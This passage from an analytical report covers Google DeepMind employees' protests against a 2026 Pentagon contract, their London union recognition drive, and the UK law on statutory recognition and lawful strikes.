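In October Sofia Liguori resigned as well. She had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently, and had stopped work the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as the United States. She feared helping to build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Her criticism goes further than Turner's call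 for binding limits on military use. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that racing to deploy general-purpose AI in present-day society would do more harm than good.

### Why the protest did not stop the contract

The 2026 protest drew about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 protest against Project Maven. Some of the Maven protesters also resigned while Google was still deciding what to do. Their demand was easier to meet, because Maven was worth a few million dollars and Google could let the contract expire. In 2026, staff asked Google not to expand a $200 million relationship with the Pentagon, and they published their letter on the day Google signed the deal.

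OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia soon followed. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google therefore had reason to think that if it refused, it would lose far more than one contract and the Pentagon would get AI from other companies.

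Fortune also reported that employees have lost leverage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She said Google had also learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise.

Turner had given up on mass protest before he began. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few people they can hardly replace. If Dean alone threatened to leave, Pichai might listen. A large group would also be easier to break up, since Google could offer retention bonuses to the group's most senior members, and the others would no longer know who was serious.

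There is some evidence that a few prominent signatories worried the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the signatures of Google researchers on the Anthropic brief had added to Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google. Memories of the mass protest over Maven also worried officials.

But nobody seems to have threatened to leave. Turner guesses that Dean never did, because the contract contains no binding concession. That is weak evidence, since Dean could have made the threat and failed to persuade Pichai. Dean left Google in August 2026, the same month DeepMind changed its leadership, but no public evidence connects either event to the contract.

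Fortune's explanation fits what happened better, because the letter's signatories had little to threaten Google with. Turner may still be right that a few irreplaceable people could have stopped the deal, but his strategy depends on their willingness to give up jobs they value. Afterwards he argued for binding contracts, independent auditors and legislation instead. Other opponents began pressing for more transparency and better oversight of military use, while staff in London sought union recognition.

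## The union drive in London, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose technology branch is United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW). They objected to Google dropping its pledge on weapons and surveillance two months earlier and to its dealings with the Israeli military. The paper also reported that five staff had resigned over these concerns. Its report relied on people involved in the drive, and the figure of 300 does not establish how many staff became members.

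One employee later gave a fuller account of the grievances in an anonymous essay, ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*. The writer claimed that Google dropped the pledge without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team, then ignored a petition against the change signed by several hundred employees. The essay also treats as confirmed the whistleblower's allegation that Israel's military used Gemini to analyse drone footage. That allegation remains unproven, and Google disputes the significance of the complaint.

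The unions were already organising at Google over ordinary workplace issues. The Communication Workers Union's *Google Workers* traces their campaign to the layoffs of 2023, when UTAW and Unite the Union, a large general union, helped staff press Google to follow the legal minimums on redundancy. The two unions then sought recognition, meaning that Google would accept them as the bargaining representatives of staff across Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists layoffs, reorganisations, pay and grievance procedures among the reasons, and does not mention military work.

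That campaign probably led to an application to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can impose union recognition on an employer. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025), a page dated 21 November 2025, covers a joint application by Unite and the CWU concerning Google UK Limited. In April 2026 the page had a progress document but no decision. In May a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. It is unclear whether by then the unions had withdrawn the application, the CAC had rejected it or it was still pending.

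### The request of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon agreement became public, the CWU and Unite asked DeepMind's management to recognise them jointly. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. The CWU dated the vote to May, but Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* dated it to April, citing employees who had spoken to The Guardian. If April is right, the members voted while Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon.

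News outlets ran headlines saying that DeepMind staff had voted to unionise, while Google's spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize". Only people who had already joined the CWU could vote, so Google was right that the staff as a whole had not voted. The union did not give the turnout in its announcement, and a result of 98% among members is a poor guide to what their colleagues want.

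The organisers had four demands about the lab's work:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military;
- the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The first three largely repeat what staff had asked for in the 2024 letter or lost in the 2025 revision. The right to refuse is new and is the only one of the four that concerns an employee's own duties. An essay on ZNetwork added a more traditional aim, assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

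The unions gave Google ten working days to reply, and it answered on the last day, 19 May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quoted a spokesperson's statement that Google had declined voluntary recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". But Google offered to negotiate through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service for workplace disputes.

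When an employer refuses recognition but agrees to negotiate, as Google did, the unions must normally wait another 20 working days before they can apply to the CAC. If the employer proposes help from Acas and the unions turn it down or don't answer, they can't apply at all. The unions therefore had good reason to accept. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that the offer delayed a process that could force Google to recognise the unions. In the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), a spokesperson welcomed the talks and said that unprecedented numbers of DeepMind employees had joined in recent months.

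### The talks fail

Without an extension, the negotiating period would have ended on 17 June, but the unions did not apply to the CAC until 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says the meetings left staff feeling that Google was not taking their demands seriously. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that "management has refused to come to the table". He said managers had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

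Google rejects this account. Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, told WIRED that the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union. He said it had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed" and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

Neither side has published a record of the meetings, so outsiders can't judge who was more reasonable. Companies usually send labour relations staff to talks about recognition, so their presence isn't evidence of bad faith. But these staff are unlikely to have any authority over Google's dealings with military customers, which many of the organisers wanted to discuss, so both sides' accounts of the meetings may be accurate.

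Google has been more accommodating towards another union. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported on 2 November that Google would let Prospect recruit staff at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. A new law had given unions a right of access to workplaces. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reported that the agreement lets Prospect talk to employees about the benefits of joining a union. It does not require Google to bargain with Prospect.

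### How a union can force recognition

The DeepMind application falls under rules that Parliament changed in the Employment Rights Act 2025. The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications received on or after 30 October 2026, and the unions filed theirs two weeks after that date.

A panel made up of a chair, someone with experience representing employers and someone with experience representing workers first decides whether to accept the application. The unions must show that at least 10% of the workers in their proposed bargaining unit, the group for whom they want to negotiate, are already members. That would be 100 people in a unit of 1,000. If most of the 300 people in the 2025 report joined, stayed and work in the unit, the unions should easily meet that threshold. The 2025 Act removed a second requirement, to show that a majority of the unit was likely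 to favour recognition. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked non-members to sign because of that requirement.

The panel also checks for rival unions. If Prospect reached 10% membership in the same unit and applied before the CAC had accepted either application, the CAC would have to reject both. A recognition agreement between Google and Prospect that covered even one worker in the unit could also block the CWU and Unite. Nothing public suggests that Google or Prospect plans either step.

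The next stage is to decide which workers the bargaining unit covers, and estimates of its size differ. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", the CWU said in May that the drive covered over 1,000 workers, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200 for the London office. These figures may not all count the same group. Google had to send the CAC a list of the workers within five working days of receiving the application, and the CAC tells the unions the total, so both sides should now know the number.

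The two sides have 20 working days after acceptance to agree on the unit, with the CAC's help. If they fail, the panel decides, and it must put compatibility with "effective management" ahead of every other consideration. A larger unit could hurt the unions, because they would have to meet the 10% test again and win over people they had not tried to recruit. UTAW has had such a dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes how talks over the foundation's British staff broke down over whether to include managers. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October to settle the question.

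The unions can win without a ballot if more than half the unit are members, although the CAC may still order one, for example in the interests of good industrial relations. Otherwise there is a secret ballot, and the unions need a majority of those who vote.

Suppose 600 people vote in a unit of 1,000, with 350 in favour and 250 against. The unions win under the current rule, but they would have lost under the old one, which also required the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit. They would have needed 400 votes, or two-thirds of those cast. Not voting therefore helped the employer. The old requirement made no difference once about 800 people voted, since any majority would then include at least 400 people.

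The change matters for DeepMind's organisers, who told Steinhorn that they hoped for a turnout of over 50% in an office of 1,200. If 610 people voted, the unions would win with 310 yes votes, whereas the old rule would have required 480. A weakness of the current rule is that it sets no minimum turnout. In a workforce of 1,000, 101 votes out of 200 could secure recognition for everyone, and Google could reasonably doubt that such a union represented its staff. The old rule had the opposite fault of treating people who didn't vote as opponents.

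If the unions lose, the CAC cannot accept another application from them for substantially the same unit for three years. The same bar applies if they withdraw after the CAC has accepted their application. If the CAC accepted the earlier application over Google UK, and that unit was substantially the same as the one at DeepMind, Google could argue that the new application is barred.

On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote of an "upcoming union election". That is premature, because no public notice shows that the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has accepted the application or set a ballot date. The panel's normal ten working days to decide on acceptance ended on 26 November, but it can extend that period. If the parties contested the bargaining unit and every stage took its standard time, the ballot would fall in about late February 2027. It could take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition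 at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the CAC ruled against it in June 2026, according to the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

### What Google would have to negotiate

Even a clear victory would not give staff a say over the Pentagon agreement or Project Nimbus. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, plus "any other matters agreed by the parties". If Google and the unions couldn't agree on how to bargain, the CAC could impose a procedure that a court would enforce. The procedure would require Google to negotiate on those three subjects, but not to accept the unions' proposals.

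Google now takes this position too, according to the two anonymous employees who spoke to Steinhorn for a newsletter sympathetic to their cause. They say management argues that staff can't negotiate over whether to work on particular contracts or technologies. This is largely right about what the law can force Google to discuss, but the law does not stop Google from discussing more. Google could still recognise the unions voluntarily on any terms it liked, or add subjects to the negotiations after a ballot.

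The right to refuse work looks like the easiest of the four demands to put into a collective agreement between the union and the company. British law presumes that such agreements are not themselves legally binding, but their terms can become part of each worker's employment contract. A clause allowing engineers to decline military projects without punishment would suit that arrangement because it concerns their own duties, and an engineer could then rely on it in court. A promise not to sell AI to an army would be much harder to turn into a personal right because it concerns the company's customers.

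A right to refuse would also do less than its supporters may expect. An engineer could use it to avoid a purpose-built military project, but most of DeepMind's contribution to military work comes through general models like Gemini. ZNetwork's essayist concedes that a model can have military uses its builders never intended. Someone who improves Gemini's ability to read images for medical research may also improve it for a military customer. To avoid contributing at all, they would have to refuse to work on Gemini, which Google is unlikely to allow.

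An ethics body would come closer to addressing the organisers' main concern. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain their leverage through a seat in the company's ethics reviews, in deployment decisions "or even on the Alphabet board". Google could agree to any of these, but no ballot can compel it to. The company also has a serious objection, because around a thousand employees in London would gain influence over sales that affect the whole company, including colleagues who want to support their countries' armed forces. This objection is weaker against a body that could only investigate and advise.

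Staff have already pressed the company over one of their employment terms without a union agreement. When Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026, she published an employment contract that barred DeepMind researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the lab. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses, including in existing contracts. That would make it easier for staff to criticise military work in public after they leave, but it would not change the work itself.

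### Could staff strike over military customers?

The CWU told Nolan that its campaign included "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A union in Britain can call a strike without recognition, but it must hold a proper ballot and give the employer notice, and the strike must concern a "trade dispute". Otherwise, Google could ask a court to stop the strike and sue the union for its losses.

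The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects, such as terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition. Customers and foreign policy are not among these subjects, so a strike to make Google cancel its contract with the Pentagon would probably be unlawful.

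In 1977 the Court of Appeal ruled on a similar case, *BBC v Hearn*. A broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The court held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, added that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

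DeepMind's organisers have asked for almost exactly that kind of term, a right to refuse military work. A strike for that right would be more likely to be lawful than a strike against the military contracts, but a court could still rule against it. In *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the issue into workers' contracts. A judge would ask what the dispute was mainly about, and Google could point to the unions' demand that it stop supplying two armed forces.

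A strike over union recognition would be safer for the unions, because the Act expressly covers recognition disputes. If Google kept refusing to recognise them, they could ballot for a strike on that ground, provided the dispute was mainly about recognition. Staff who stopped work on Gemini without a union's backing would have much less legal protection. They would be breaking their contracts, and employees dismissed during unofficial action generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

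A lawful strike could hurt Google. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes", although she did not think one was close. The current employees said that DeepMind's researchers are scarce and the lab worries about losing them. A strike would give staff more leverage than the open letters did, because it would harm the company without requiring anyone to resign. Its effect would depend on how many people joined, and a British ballot would not cover the Google staff who work on Gemini outside London.

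The researcher who spoke to Nolan expected the union to have this kind of indirect influence. The researcher said leverage at Google had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" to outweigh their value. Recognition would help by giving the unions regular meetings with management and a stronger claim to speak for the staff. But if Google refused to discuss its military customers at those meetings, the unions would need another lawful dispute before they could use a strike to change its mind.
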